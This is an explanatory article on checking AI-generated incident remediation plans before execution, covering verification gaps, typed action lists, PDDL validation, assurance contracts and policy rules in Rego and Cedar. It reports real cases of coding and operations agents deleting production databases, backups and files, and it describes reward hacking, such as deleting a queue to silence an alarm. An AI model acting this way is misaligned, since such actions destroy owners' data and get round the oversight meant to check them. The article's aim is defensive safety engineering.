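# Verifying and Explaining AI-Generated Remediation Plans Before They Are Executed

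## What it means to verify a remediation plan before acting

A remediation plan is an ordered set of actions meant to bring a failing computer system back to an acceptable state. Engineers used to write these plans by hand, but AI agents now write many of them. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to use and acts on the results. Verifying a plan means checking, before anyone runs it, that it will do what the system's owners want and nothing they would object to. This matters because a repair acts on production, the live systems customers are using, and a wrong repair can do more damage than the original fault.

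### From the alert to the plan

An incident usually begins with an alert. Monitoring software tracks figures such as error rates and response times, and pages the on-call engineer when one crosses a threshold. The engineer looks for the cause in metrics (measurements such as memory use), logs (messages that programs write as they run) and traces (records of a single request's path through many services). After diagnosing the problem, the engineer first mitigates it, which means stopping the harm to users, for instance by returning a service to its earlier version. Repair, which removes the underlying cause, may follow days later. Madhu Balaji, an architect at Amazon's cloud division AWS, says in InfoQ (2026) that finding the cause after a 2 a.m. page routinely takes hours. AWS has a commercial interest in this estimate because it sells an agent that does this work.

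The plan is based on the diagnosis. According to AWS's documentation for that agent, a mitigation plan contains actions to resolve the incident, ways to confirm that they succeeded, and ways to reverse them. AWS's examples are modest. The agent may recommend undoing a recent code change that has overloaded a database, or raising a limit that traffic has exceeded.

Agents took on remediation gradually. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers from 2020 to 2024 on language models in IT operations and sorted the ways models help with remediation into five levels of automation. At the lowest level, a model answers an engineer's questions. At the higher levels, it proposes a mitigation in words, recommends an existing command, writes a new script, or runs the script itself. Only proposing mitigations existed before language models, and by the end of 2024 few researchers had tried automatic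 execution.

Commercial products have since moved up the scale. AWS's Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent, could only read data from customers' systems until an update on 25 August 2026 let it make changes. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested the new function on a demonstration system with a broken network route. The agent found the fault and proposed a new route. After Takayama pressed a button to approve it, the agent added the route and the application recovered.

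### What an unchecked repair can do

Approval of that kind protects a system only if the person approving knows what the action will do. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (Grigorev, 2026) describes an evening in February 2026 when that knowledge was missing. Grigorev was moving a website to AWS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent used Terraform, an infrastructure-as-code tool that builds servers, networks and databases from files describing them. Terraform records the real resources it manages in a state file, which Grigorev had left on an old computer. Without that file, Terraform had no record of any existing infrastructure and started to build everything a second time.

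Grigorev noticed, stopped the run, and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it was doing so, Grigorev fetched the old state file and pointed the agent to it. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, then said it would use "terraform destroy", a command that removes everything in the state file, because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates another way. The reasoning looked sound to Grigorev, who let the command run. But the old file listed the live course platform of DataTalks.Club, a site with two and a half years of students' work. The command removed the platform's database, network, servers and automated backups. AWS's support staff found one surviving snapshot that was invisible to the customer, and restored it after 24 hours.

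Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev had already caught that mistake when the cleanup caused the damage. The cleanup was itself a small remediation plan, and nobody checked the list of what it would delete. A dry run, which shows what a change would do without making it, would have printed that list.

Such cases rarely involve an attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects 253 reported incidents involving AI agents, of which 72 were eligible and had caused real-world harm. No attacker was involved in 62 of those 72. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, as at DataTalks.Club, and taking high-impact actions without a confirmation or a limit.

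Wang and colleagues also rebuilt 96 incidents offline, nearly always alongside a control that lacked only the hazard blamed in the original report. In one of these incidents, from July 2025, the software company Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. In the rebuilt version, the agent has to fix a bug in a program whose tests use the production database, and running the tests to check the fix wipes 1,206 records. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions, but in none of the 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database. Across all the replications, five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. These rates do not measure how often agents cause damage in everyday work, because the researchers started from cases that had gone wrong. Only 2 of the 199 incidents eligible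 for replication came from cloud operations, and far more came from coding. The comparison with the controls is still good evidence that an ordinary hazard, such as a shared database, is enough to produce the harm.

### An example plan

In an invented example, an online shop's checkout has started to fail. Its database accepts a fixed number of connections at a time, and all of them are in use. Customers cannot pay, and unprocessed orders are piling up in a queue. An agent investigates and proposes four steps, each with a fault that is not apparent from its wording.

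| Step | Reason for it | Hidden fault |
|---|---|---|
| A. Return the checkout service to its previous version | The failures began after the last release | The last release changed the database's table layout, so the old version can no longer save orders |
| B. Raise the database's connection limit, which restarts it | All connections are in use | The restart cuts off every other service that uses the database |
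| C. Open the firewall between checkout and database | Checkout's logs show failed connections to the database | The rule admits traffic from any address, including the whole internet |
| D. Delete the backlog in the order queue | The waiting orders would flood the database as soon as it recovers | The queue holds the only copy of orders that customers have already paid for |

An experienced engineer could have written this plan while handling an incident at night. Steps A and B are the kinds of action AWS gives as examples of sensible mitigation.

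### Verification as a relation

People speak of a "verified plan" as though verification were a property of the plan alone. It is a relation between the plan and three other things. A checker E accepts a plan P against requirements R under an environment model M:

E(P, R, M) = pass

The notation comes from *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which uses P for software written by an agent or a developer. P can equally stand for a remediation plan, which is also a set of instructions that will act on real systems. R is the written list of what must hold. For the shop, it might include the postcondition "checkout accepts orders" and the invariant "the database is never reachable from the internet". M is the description of the real systems that the check relies on, such as which services exist, which share a database and what each command does. M is not a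 language model. E may be a human reviewer, a set of automated rules, a simulator or a mathematical proof. The same plan can pass under one choice of R, M and E and fail under another, so calling a plan verified without specifying them leaves out most of what a reader needs to know.

The shop's owners, however, want the plan to satisfy their intent, I, in the real world, W. Getting from "E accepted P" to "P satisfies I in W" requires three inferences, and each can fail.

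The first inference is that a plan that passes the checker meets the written requirements. An evaluation gap exists when E passes a plan that breaks R in some situation that M allows for. Suppose the shop has written down its invariant about the internet, and M contains the new firewall rule in step C exactly. The checker tests the rule by simulating connections from a dozen of the shop's own addresses. All of them behave as expected, so the plan passes, even though R and M contained everything needed to find the fault.

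The second inference is from the written requirements to what people want, and the difference between the two is the requirement gap. Suppose R requires a working checkout and an order queue with fewer than 1,000 entries. Step D meets the queue requirement immediately by discarding orders that customers have paid for. No one wrote down that paid orders must be kept, because no one imagined a repair that would lose them.

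The third inference is from the environment model to reality, and the difference between the two is the model gap. If M still describes the table layout from before the last release, Step A passes because the old version of checkout can save orders under that layout, even though it cannot save any in the real database.

The fault in step B could fall under either of the last two headings. If M omits that the warehouse service uses the same database, the gap is in the model. If M includes this fact but R has no requirement that the warehouse stay online, the gap is in the requirements. The distinction is useful in practice because a gap in the model calls for a better inventory of systems, while a gap in the requirements calls for a conversation with the people who run the warehouse.

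Each of the three gaps can lead to a false acceptance, in which a check passes a plan that would do something unacceptable in reality. A formal proof can rule out only the false acceptances that come from the evaluation gap. It does this by covering every situation that M allows, whereas a test covers only a sample. For step C, a proving tool can reason about all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses at once, and it would find that the rule lets in outsiders. If the proof system is sound, it will never pass a plan that violates R under M.

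The proof, however, assumes R and M and does not establish them. Krentsel and colleagues consider proving the plan safe under a fuller description of the world, but that description is still a model and may also omit something important. The requirements raise a similar difficulty. People recognise some of what they want only when they see it violated, and they cannot feasibly write down a judgement on every possible outcome in advance. The shop can add "no paid order may be lost" once somebody thinks of it, but it has no procedure for showing that the list is then complete.

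The argument applies to open and changing systems, and Krentsel and colleagues grant exceptions. For a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, one can state the whole requirement, list every input and close all the gaps for that one property. Some questions about a remediation plan are nearly as narrow, such as whether its text contains a delete command, but whether the deletion matters is an open question.

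Adding reviewers therefore helps less than expected. Krentsel and colleagues point out that automated reviewers working from the same requirements and the same model share the same omissions. Ten agents that check step A against the old table layout will all approve it. Exposing the fault requires evidence from outside, either from the live database or from someone who remembers the release.

These gaps existed before AI agents, but agents make them more dangerous in two ways. An agent that revises its plan until the checker accepts it is in effect searching for whatever R and M leave out. If success is measured by the alarm on the order queue, the quickest way to silence the alarm is to delete the queue. Krentsel and colleagues call this reward hacking, and it requires no intent to deceive. An agent can also invent a premise. If it wrongly assumes that the queue keeps copies of deleted orders,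 a checker that makes the same assumption will not catch the error.

### Four questions in one

"Is this plan verified?" can stand for at least four questions, and a plan may do well on one and badly on the next.

A plan is well formed if every step names an existing action, its target and all the values it needs. "Open the firewall between checkout and database" fails this check because it gives neither a port nor an address range. The other checks are of little use until the step includes both.

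A permission check compares each action with the organisation's rules and with the access rights of whoever will run it. A permitted action may still be a bad one. According to a Financial Times account summarised by The Decoder, engineers at AWS let the company's coding agent Kiro make certain changes in mid-December 2025, and the agent settled on a plan to "delete and recreate the environment". The account says a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours. Amazon disputes this account, saying that the cause was a role with misconfigured access rights, that the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions, and that any tool or manual action could have had the same result. Amazon's explanation covers why the deletion was possible, but access rights can't explain why deletion looked like a good repair.

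A plan can also be correct when the agent has no permission to carry it out. In another of Takayama's tests, the fault was a missing firewall rule in front of a database. The agent's plan would have restored the rule, but the agent could not run it because that action was not on AWS's list of supported actions.

*Will it work?* This question concerns the plan's postconditions, which are the things that must be true after it has run. A shallow check can mislead in Step A, because the old version of checkout starts normally and reports that it is healthy, then fails on the first order.

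*Will it harm anything else?* The faults in steps B, C and D fall under this question. Of the four questions, this one requires the most from the environment model, because the model has to cover systems that nobody has connected with the incident. A single command can affect more than its name suggests. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes how, in April 2026, an agent working for the startup PocketOS deleted a storage volume with one call to its hosting provider. The call also deleted the backups, which were on the same volume.

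### The diagnosis beneath the plan

A plan can pass all four questions and still address the wrong cause. Suppose a monthly reporting job, rather than the new release, is holding the shop's database connections. Even a flawless version of step A would then return checkout safely to its old version without fixing the problem. The diagnosis is one of the claims in M, so an error in it is a model gap.

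Some checks depend on the diagnosis more than others. A team can check whether a firewall rule exposes the database, or whether the shop's policy allows a restart at midday, without knowing why checkout failed, but it must know the cause to determine whether the plan will end the incident. A team that doubts the diagnosis can therefore still learn a good deal about a plan's safety, and it may reasonably prefer steps that do no harm if the diagnosis is wrong. A correct diagnosis can also lead to a harmful plan. At DataTalks.Club, the agent correctly explained why there were duplicate resources, but its way of removing them destroyed the platform.

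### Checks before the plan and monitoring during it

Verification happens before the first action, while monitoring happens as the plan runs and can catch problems that no earlier check could have detected. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recounts a case from July 2025 in which a user asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The plan was to create the folder and then move each file into it, and a reviewer would have had no reason to object. But the command to create the folder failed, and the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. The move commands then destroyed the files one after another. Preventing this required testing the second step's precondition, that the folder existed, just before moving the first file.

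A verdict can also go out of date between approval and execution. A plan that a reviewer rightly approved at 2:10 may be wrong by 2:40 if another team changes the database at 2:30. Krentsel and colleagues define false acceptance so that harm from such a change need not count as one, because the plan was acceptable under the conditions at the time it passed. They recommend monitoring each important assumption and deciding in advance how to respond if it stops being true, such as by halting the rollout.

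Monitoring does not replace checking a plan beforehand, because by the time a monitor reports that the order queue is empty, the paid orders are gone. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) describes a slower version of the same problem. It responds to developer Boris Tane's proposal that agents handle every alert first and page a human only when they are stuck. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but fears an incident too complex for the agents, in which they keep attempting repairs and each attempt makes matters worse. The engineers who finally step in then face both the original fault and everything the agents have done to it. This is a forecast, but the Gemini case has the same pattern on a small scale.

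### Whether a plan can be checked and whether a person can understand it

A plan is verifiable if a checker can test it against R and M, and explainable if a person can see why the agent proposed it. A plan can have either quality without the other.

Suppose somebody corrects step C so that the rule admits only the checkout service. The step is now well formed, permitted and harmless, and would pass every safety check, but it is still unnecessary. A database with no free connections rejects new ones from checkout, and in a log this can look much like a blocked network. An approver who saw the evidence behind the step would notice that checkout had been reaching the database all along, and would remove the step.

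The agent at DataTalks.Club gave a clear reason for its command, which persuaded an experienced engineer, but nobody had checked that reason against the state file. A fluent explanation can even make people less likely to check, because it removes the unease that might have prompted them to.

Both qualities were lacking during a series of outages in November 2026, if the people interviewed in *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) are right. AI tools had uncovered large numbers of security flaws, and organisations were hurrying to fix them. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly implemented fixes to outages at several banks and at the US National Security Agency. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, blamed how little approvers can see: "The person approving the patch sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches." Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity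 Alliance blamed the volume of updates, which leaves staff without time to test each one. A better explanation would help with Shah's problem but not much with Steinhauer's, since somebody still has to read it. Automated checks are a more promising answer to Steinhauer's.

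## Writing the plan so that it can be checked

An agent can write a repair plan as prose, shell commands, or a mixture of the two. A checker can verify little about such a plan, because neither form has a fixed way to state what each step will change.

### Why prose and shell commands resist checking

*SHIELDS* (2026), a system in which AI agents tighten the security settings of Linux servers, shows the problem with writing plans in prose. Its instructions tell one agent to describe a fix in words, submit the description for review, and run commands on the server once the reviewer approves. The instructions don't require anyone to compare those commands with the approved description, so the actual repair could differ from the one approved. Because the agent may also go ahead with its best plan after three rejections, the review is not a gate, meaning a check that an action must pass and that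 the planner cannot bypass.

A checker can't easily tell what a shell command will do. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) explains that a command receives its arguments as plain strings and interprets them itself, so no outside rule separates a sensible value from a disastrous one. Flags also change what a command does. The command "rm" deletes a single file and fails on a directory, "rm -r" deletes a directory and everything in it, and "rm -rf" does the same without reporting an error if something is missing. The result also depends on what is on the disk. To explore these possibilities for "rm" alone, the paper's tool generated 8,749,056 combinations of arguments and file states. Whole scripts are even harder to check, and *ShellVis* (2026) cites hidden state and irreversible operations among the reasons why even experts struggle with them.

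### Actions from a typed list

The alternative is to make the agent choose from a list of typed actions. Each has a name and a fixed set of parameters, and each parameter accepts only one kind of value, such as a service, a port or a range of addresses. In this form the shop's plan might read:

```
A  roll_back(service = checkout, from = 42, to = 41)
B  set_connection_limit(database = orders-db, from = 200, to = 400, restart = now)
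C  allow_traffic(source = 0.0.0.0/0, target = orders-db, port = 5432)
D  purge_queue(queue = orders, messages = all)
```

Step C must now include a source, which the word "between" left out. That source is 0.0.0.0/0, which means every IPv4 address, and a simple program can spot it. The restart in Step B is now explicit. Steps A and D still look as harmless as they did in prose, because their faults depend on facts about the database and the queue that are not in any parameter.

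*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for security teams in which the model can choose only from a list of actions: blocking an address, killing a process, quarantining or deleting a file, disabling a user, or running a script from a prepared template. The model supplies the action's argument but never writes the command. Other software confirms that the action is on the list and that the argument has the right form, then inserts the argument into a template for the right operating system. Finally, it scans the finished command for forbidden programs and suspicious characters.

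Koutidis and colleagues fed the system 54 simulated alerts from three kinds of attack, and it proposed 41 actions, all held for human approval. In 36 cases it correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address. In one case it correctly proposed killing a process but took the target from the wrong field of the alert. The argument check would have stopped this action because the value did not have the form of a process number, but it would have passed the number of an unrelated process. In the last four cases an attacker was using a valid account, and the model proposed blocking an address when it should have disabled the user. Koutidis and colleagues count this error as contained because blocking an address is on the list, but the containment is weak because the attacker could log in again from elsewhere. A typed list limits how an action can go wrong, but other checks must establish that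 the action and its target are correct.

However, a plan cannot include a repair that is not on the list. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their list favours containing an attack over repairing the damage, because it leaves out software patches and configuration rollbacks. Similarly, AWS's agent diagnosed Takayama's missing firewall rule but had no supported action for restoring it. The best repair for the shop might be a small patch to release 42, which an agent with only the four actions above cannot propose.

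An entry called "run any command" would remove the limit and bring back every problem of the shell. *EAIR* (2026), a toolkit for repairing systems made of several AI agents, starts with a list of twelve repair templates and restricts how it can be extended. Anyone adding a template must do so before the repair begins and declare its parameters, the type of target it acts on, a safety invariant, the minimum conditions for success and a rule for validating it. The toolkit also rejects any part of the resulting change that it can't trace to an item in the plan, a comparison that *SHIELDS* doesn't make.

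### When a plan is valid

Type checking determines whether each step is well formed. Checking whether the steps fit together requires a description of what each step needs and what it changes. Researchers in automated planning have had a standard way to write these descriptions since 1971, when Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed the planner STRIPS at the Stanford Research Institute.

A state *s* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action *a* has a set of preconditions, pre(*a*), a set of facts it makes true, add(*a*), and a set of facts it makes false, del(*a*). A plan is a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ that starts in state *s*₀ and aims at a goal *G*, which is also a set of facts. The plan is valid if two conditions hold:

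- for every step *i*, pre(*a*ᵢ) ⊆ *s*ᵢ₋₁, and the step then produces *s*ᵢ = (*s*ᵢ₋₁ \ del(*a*ᵢ)) ∪ add(*a*ᵢ);
- at the end, *G* ⊆ *s*ₙ.

Each action's preconditions must hold in the state just before it, each action produces the next state, and the goal must hold in the final state.

We can try this by hand with just steps A and B. The agent's diagnosis is that release 42 is holding the database's connections, so its goal is {checkout runs 41, connections free}. Someone has described the two actions as follows:

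| Step | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | checkout runs 42; tables fit 41 | checkout runs 41 | checkout runs 42 |
| B | limit is 200 | limit is 400; connections free | limit is 200; warehouse online |

Suppose first that the starting state comes from an inventory made before the last release:

*s*₀ = {checkout runs 42, tables fit 41, limit is 200, warehouse online}

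Both preconditions of step A are in *s*₀. Carrying out step A gives *s*₁ = {checkout runs 41, tables fit 41, limit is 200, warehouse online}. Step B needs only the limit of 200, which is in *s*₁, and it produces *s*₂ = {checkout runs 41, tables fit 41, limit is 400, connections free}. Both facts in the goal are in *s*₂, so the plan is valid.

The same plan fails the check when the starting state comes from the live database. The last release changed the table layout, so "tables fit 41" is missing from *s*₀. Step A's preconditions are no longer a subset of the state, so the check stops at the first step and reports the missing fact.

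The first run also ended with the warehouse offline, and the plan still passed because the goal didn't mention the warehouse. Adding "warehouse online" to the goal would make the plan fail at its last state, since step B removes that fact and no later step restores it.

Planners write such descriptions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 so that planning programs could compete on the same problems. As *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a PDDL specification has two files. The domain file defines the types of object and the actions with their preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, starting facts and goal of one particular task. Step A's action would look like this in the domain file:

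```
(:action roll-back
  :parameters (?s - service ?new ?old - version)
  :precondition (and (runs ?s ?new) (tables-fit ?old))
  :effect (and (runs ?s ?old) (not (runs ?s ?new))))
```

A program called VAL reads the two files and a plan, and automates the check done by hand in the last few paragraphs. The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) works the same way. In the notation E(P, R, M), VAL is the checker E, the goal is the requirements R, and the domain file and starting facts are the environment model M. Like a formal proof, VAL addresses only the evaluation gap.

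The basic definition does not represent time, so it cannot distinguish a warehouse that is offline for thirty seconds from one that is offline all day. A later version, PDDL 2.1, adds time and numbers. The basic definition also assumes a known starting state, which becomes harder to supply as a plan touches more systems.

### The assurance contract

A valid plan may still be one that the agent has no business carrying out. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of AI agents in network and IT operations, propose what they call an operational assurance contract. It fixes in advance what an agent may do at a given level of autonomy and what it must show before doing it. They distinguish four levels: an assistant that only reads, an analyst that diagnoses, a planner that can carry out a limited set of changes, and a controller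 that acts continuously within a narrow range. The contract for level *k* has five parts:

C_k = (tools, evidence, gates, duties, budgets)

The shop's agent belongs at the third level, and its contract might read as follows.

| Part | What it fixes | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | What the agent may read, propose and execute | Reads all metrics and logs; proposes any listed action; executes only rollbacks and limit changes |
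| Evidence | What it must collect before acting | Current connections by service; recent releases; table layout |
| Gates | Checks that it cannot bypass | Policy, invariants, risk limit, human approval |
| Duties | How it rolls out, reverses and records a change | Staged rollout, rollback plan, signed record, 30 minutes of observation |
| Budgets | Limits on tool calls, text processed, time and risk | 40 queries and 15 minutes, then it hands over to a person |

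Bilal and colleagues advise against giving agents broad shell access by default, because the first row is of little use if one of the tools can run any command.

They write a gate as a function that returns 1 to allow an action *a* and 0 to refuse it:

g_k(*a*, evidence trace, policy, invariants) ∈ {0, 1}

The evidence trace is the record of every query the agent ran and the answer it received. For network changes they give a more concrete version, which returns 1 only if the change complies with policy, a verifier confirms the invariants, and a risk score stays at or below the threshold for that level of autonomy. The score is a weighted sum:

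Risk = α · Blast + β · Novelty + γ · (1 − Coverage)

Blast estimates how much the change could affect, Novelty measures its distance from changes known to be safe, and Coverage measures how well existing tests exercise what it touches. Suppose step B scores 0.6 for Blast, 0.2 for Novelty and 0.5 for Coverage, with each weight set to one third. Its risk is then 0.43, and a threshold of 0.3 would block it. Better tests that raised Coverage to 0.9 would lower the risk to 0.3 and satisfy this part of the gate, although the restart would still cut off the warehouse. The result depends heavily on the weights and the threshold, which the survey leaves each organisation to calibrate.

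A gate also needs a rule for checks whose result is unknown. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes a similar contract for high-risk agents. The contract blocks the action if a mandatory check fails or its result is unknown. It also ties each approval to the exact versions of the inputs, rules and components in the evidence that the reviewer saw, so an approval of one plan cannot carry over to a revised one.

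### A review bundle for step B

At the third level, the person approving a change receives a review bundle instead of a transcript of the agent's conversation. Bilal and colleagues define the bundle as six items: the proposed change, its preconditions, the checks, the plan for a canary (a trial on a small part of the system first), the rollback plan, and pointers into the evidence trace. A bundle for step B could look like this.

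| Item | Content for step B |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Raise the connection limit of orders-db from 200 to 400 and restart it |
| Preconditions | The limit is still 200; the server has memory for 200 more connections; no backup is running; the standby copy is up to date; the warehouse team has paused its work |
| Checks | Well-formed action: pass. Restart policy: pass. Database unreachable from the internet: pass. Rehearsal on a test copy: pass, restart took 40 seconds. Warehouse paused: **unknown** |
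| Canary | Change and restart the standby copy, watch it for ten minutes, then change the main database |
| Rollback | Trigger: the database still refuses connections after two minutes, or memory use passes 90%. Steps: set the limit back to 200 and restart again, which disconnects every service a second time |
| Evidence | Query 3: 200 of 200 connections in use at 02:04. Query 5: checkout, warehouse and reporting all hold connections. Query 8: 11 GB of memory free |

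The fault that step B's original wording concealed is now visible. To fill in the preconditions, the agent had to find out who else uses the database, and the results of query 5 included the warehouse. Since nobody has confirmed that the warehouse is ready, a gate that blocks on unknown results returns 0. Query 5 could also test the diagnosis if it counted each service's connections. This example doesn't show how well a tired engineer would read such a bundle at night.

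Nobody has tested the contract as a whole. Bilal and colleagues call their equations a proposed template for design and reporting. Among the 185 sources they reviewed, they found 13 AI systems evaluated on operational work, five of which could propose or make limited changes. No evaluation of these systems covered the full chain from proposal through independent verification and execution to rollback. Individual parts, such as network verifiers, have a longer record, but it doesn't show how an agent behaves when all the parts are in place.

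### Who writes the preconditions and effects

Everything above depends on descriptions that somebody has to write. If the description of step B had left "warehouse online" out of the facts the step makes false, VAL would have passed the plan even with the warehouse in the goal. The danger is greatest when one AI writes both the plan and the description, because the same mistaken belief can affect both.

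Language models did badly in early tests of this task. For *Text2World*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models plain-language descriptions of 101 planning domains and asked for the formal actions. Before any correction, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored below 60% on both preconditions and effects, measured by F1, which penalises missing and superfluous items. Most of the errors they examined by hand were omissions, which are worse for verification because a missing precondition can only make a checker more lenient. They also found that a model's judgement of which descriptions contained errors rarely matched human judgement beyond chance. Agreement was 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a second model was little use for finding errors.

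Newer results are much better, though the task is easier. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six models translate the informal goals of video game testers. Every model was right more than 92% of the time, and the best was right 96% of the time. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, had models write whole problem files, with objects, starting facts and goal. They accepted a file if it parsed, fitted the domain, led to a plan that VAL passed, and satisfied a language model acting as critic. With GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, between 93% and 100% of files in the classical domains were accepted.

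On problems with time and numbers, acceptance was just as high, but only 7% to 25% of the files matched the reference version. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, since one task can have several correct encodings. A hand check of 24 files from the main experiments, which used the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, gives better evidence of errors. Seven of the files misrepresented the task, and the critic had accepted three of those seven. A plan can therefore be valid for the encoded problem without solving the actual task. Neither study asked the models to write preconditions and effects, and Rosa and colleagues state that they assume a correct domain file. For a repair plan, the domain file is the part most likely to be wrong.

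Work on real operating documents has a similar gap. *From Legacy to Standard* (Akbari Gurabi, Nitz and colleagues, 2025) used models to translate 40 security playbooks, or written procedures for handling incidents, into a machine-readable standard called CACAO. GPT-4o made almost no syntax errors after five rounds of correction. On the ten playbooks that people had also translated, its workflows were close to the human versions, scoring 0.15 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. But correct syntax doesn't guarantee the same meaning, and the paper warns that requiring a model to complete every field can lead it to invent content. The translation also left out commands and targets, which a checker of repairs needs most. *Generating Structured Plan Representation of Procedures with LLMs* (Garg, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) converted standard operating procedures into decision graphs and used PDDL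 to test whether the graphs were sound. It relied on another language model to judge whether anything was missing.

People can write the descriptions themselves, but this takes a lot of work. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) notes that handwritten formal models of network protocols take much expert effort and are narrow in scope, while models extracted automatically from text are incomplete. The typed list makes plans less flexible, but it partly makes up for this because an expert can describe "set_connection_limit" once and reuse the description in every incident, which is far less work than describing each new plan. *EAIR* also requires new actions to be registered before a repair begins, so an agent can't change the description during an incident to suit its plan.

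Another safeguard is to generate the formal version several times and compare how the results behave. *Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling* (2026) used this method to locate ambiguous passages in two medical policies, and the versions agreed much better after those passages were rewritten. The method can't detect a fact missing from the source text, because every version will lack it.

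Measuring effects avoids that problem. In Lamprou and colleagues' system, a language model reads a command's manual only to list its flags and the types of its arguments. The system then runs the command many times in an isolated environment, records what it does to the files, and builds the description from those recordings. It produced correct descriptions for 59 of 60 commands. However, it covers a limited number of situations, ignores settings passed through environment variables, and records effects only on a single computer's files, whereas the shop's steps act on several services at once. For step B, the equivalent would be to restart a copy of the database with a copy of the warehouse service connected. The record would then show the lost connection even if nobody had thought to look for it.

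## Checking the plan against policy, ordering and approval rules

A plan can be well formed and valid and still break the rules of the organisation whose systems it will change. In step D of the shop's plan, for example, the queue exists, the action is on the list, and deleting the messages does empty the queue. But most operations teams forbid deleting data without a backup or approval, and a program can apply that rule without knowing why checkout failed.

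### Three types of rule

In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) built a checker for security incident response plans. Its rules specify which actions a plan must contain, which must come before others, and which need approval.

| Type | Example from security | Example for the shop | What the checker does about a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | If an attacker has opened a remote command line on a computer, isolate that computer | If a step restarts a shared database, pause the other services that use it | Inserts the missing action |
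| Ordering | Collect forensic evidence before restoring a computer, because restoring it destroys the evidence | Back up a queue before deleting from it | Inserts the missing action ahead of the one that depends on it |
| Approval | Get approval before restoring or isolating a computer | Get approval before deleting customers' data | Removes the action, or holds it for a person to decide |

Ordering rules need the most care to write. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, a system that checks the plans of customer-service agents, express them as logical formulas over the list of actions. One of their rules lets an airline's agent cancel a reservation only after it has confirmed that the customer hasn't yet flown. The shop's rule about backups has the same form:

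∀ purge *p*, ∃ backup *b*: *b* ≺ *p* ∧ *b*.queue = *p*.queue ∧ *b*.result = success

The rule requires a successful backup of a queue before that queue is deleted. If it didn't specify the same queue, a backup of the email queue would allow the deletion of a different one. The backup's success is harder to check because nobody knows the result before the plan runs. *Soteria* handles this by letting plans branch. If the plan deletes the queue only on the branch where the backup succeeded, a verifier can prove beforehand that no path deletes the queue without a successful backup.

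The formulas can also restrict where a value comes from. In the airline example, the refund amount must come from a lookup of the reservation, so the agent can't make one up. A similar rule for step C could require the address range to come from a lookup of checkout's own addresses. The range 0.0.0.0/0 didn't come from a lookup, so the step would fail the check.

### Running the rules on step D

Policy as code means writing such rules as a program that runs on every proposed change. Two widely used tools are Open Policy Agent, a free general-purpose rule engine, and Cedar, an open-source language from AWS for writing access rules.

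Open Policy Agent takes a structured document as input, evaluates rules written in a language called Rego, and returns the result. The input can be a whole plan, so the rules can compare one step with another. The shop could send it the four typed steps with a record of approvals, and write:

```
deny contains msg if {
    some i, step in input.plan
    step.action == "purge_queue"
    not backed_up_before(step.queue, i)
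    msg := sprintf("%s: no earlier backup of %s", [step.id, step.queue])
}

deny contains msg if {
    some step in input.plan
    step.action == "purge_queue"
    not input.approvals[step.id]
    msg := sprintf("%s: no approval on record", [step.id])
}

backed_up_before(queue, i) if {
    some j, earlier in input.plan
    j < i
    earlier.action == "back_up_queue"
    earlier.queue == queue
}
```

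The engine finds every step that meets all the conditions in a "deny" block. Step D meets the conditions in both blocks, so the result contains the messages "D: no earlier backup of orders" and "D: no approval on record". A gate that requires an empty result would refuse the plan. If the agent then adds a backup step before D and a manager approves the deletion, the result is empty and the plan passes.

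Cedar decides one request at a time: whether a given user or agent may take a given action on a given resource. It refuses any request that no "permit" rule covers, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides every permit. The shop's rule would be:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"purge_queue", resource)
unless {
    context has backup_done && context.backup_done &&
    context has approved && context.approved
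};
```

Cedar doesn't have access to the rest of the plan, so the shop's own software has to find out whether the backup has finished and supply the answer as "context". This makes Cedar better suited to a check just before step D runs, when the answer is known. The "has" tests are needed because a request that left out "backup_done" would otherwise cause an error, and Cedar ignores a rule that produces an error. The prohibition would then not apply, and any general permission to manage queues would allow the deletion.

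Both versions apply only to an action called "purge_queue". Suppose the agent's list also included "set_retention", which controls how long a queue keeps its messages. Setting the retention to zero hours would delete the same orders, and neither rule would apply. The shop could instead write a rule that covers every action whose description includes the loss of messages, but that rule would depend on the descriptions being accurate.

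### A test on real security incidents

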